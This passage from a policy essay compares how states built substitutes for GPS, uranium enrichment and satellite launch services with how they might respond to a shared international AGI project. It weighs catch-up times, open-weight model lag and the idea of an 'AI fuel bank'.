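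Buyers can also protect themselves by changing suppliers. Ukraine's reactors once ran almost entirely on Russian fuel. Ukraine began testing American fuel in the 2000s, bought more after Russia seized Crimea, and stopped buying from Russia after the 2022 invasion. The switch required many years of preparation and a company willing to make fuel for Soviet-designed reactors, but Ukraine did not have to build centrifuges to enrich uranium itself.

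States that buy from foreign suppliers are not necessarily content to do so. South Korea has one of the world's largest nuclear industries and has long wanted the option to enrich uranium, but its agreement with the United States requires American consent. A table of which states built their own systems would not distinguish it from a satisfied customer. Many poorer states could not have built any of these systems, so their inaction doesn't show what they wanted.

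### What the builders had in common

An earlier refusal explains less about why governments build their own systems than the well-known stories suggest. Every civilian user of GPS had the same degraded signal, but very few governments responded by building their own satellites. A shared grievance can't explain why only some built, although it may affect when they start and how easily they find the money.

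Security rivalry better distinguishes the states that built their own systems from those that did not. China and Russia could not let their armed forces depend on an American signal. India and Pakistan enriched uranium while arming against each other, and Brazil and Argentina began their enrichment programmes in secret when their military governments were rivals. The three states that enrich uranium but import the enriched fuel for their power reactors are India, Pakistan and Iran. All three have bitter conflicts with other states, and for them the right to buy fuel was never a full substitute for the technology.

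Western Europe is the main exception, because it built Ariane, Urenco and Galileo while the United States was defending it. It could afford to, and it wanted the industries as well as the independence. Its systems remained compatible with American ones, and Galileo's signals work alongside GPS under a 2004 agreement. An ally can thus build a substitute and become less dependent without ending the relationship.

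Size and cost mattered too. Smaller European states took part mainly through groups, and Britain gave up its planned navigation system when cost estimates reached billions of pounds. But a strong military motive can outweigh both, as in North Korea, which enriches uranium and launches satellites despite being one of the world's poorest countries.

These numbers would be reassuring for an ordinary service, since most users kept using it, but even a few exceptions would matter for an AGI project meant to prevent a race. About 8% of ITSO's members developed rockets. If the same share of 150 outer-tier states built their own AI systems, the project would face 12 new competitors. The cost of frontier AI would probably keep the number lower, but the states that core members fear most are also the most likely to pay it.

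### Substitutes that took longer than AI allows

Builders of these older substitutes had time to catch up.

| Substitute | Approved | First flight or service | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodif | 1973 | 1979 | 6 |
| Ariane | 1973 | 1979 | 6 |
| India's navigation system | 2006 | 2016, when the seven satellites were in orbit | 10 |
| Galileo | 2002 | 2016 | 14 |
| BeiDou, worldwide | 1994 | 2020 | 26 |

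The delays were tolerable because the products changed slowly. Reactor fuel enriched to 4% was as useful in 1979 as it had been in 1973, and a position accurate to a few metres was still valuable when Galileo arrived. Users could also rely on the original suppliers while they waited, since GPS never stopped and Intelsat kept carrying European calls.

Suppose a state needs only two years to build an AI model as capable as the best one available when it started. If the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles every four months, it will have doubled six times by then, and the state's model will handle tasks 1/64 as long as those the frontier models can complete. If the doubling takes seven months, the fraction is about 1/11. The state could aim for a more advanced model from the start, but it would have to guess what frontier models would be able to do by the time it finished.

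This calculation is too pessimistic if followers can copy. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by four months, which is far shorter than any delay in the table. Followers can download model weights, unlike rockets, but they could catch up this quickly only while developers kept publishing those weights.

Stockpiles would also work less well for AI than for nuclear fuel. Enriched uranium stored in Kazakhstan can still fuel a reactor years later, but a stored AI model goes out of date. An "AI fuel bank" would therefore need new weights every few months, and the core would have to keep supplying them during the disputes the bank was meant to cover.
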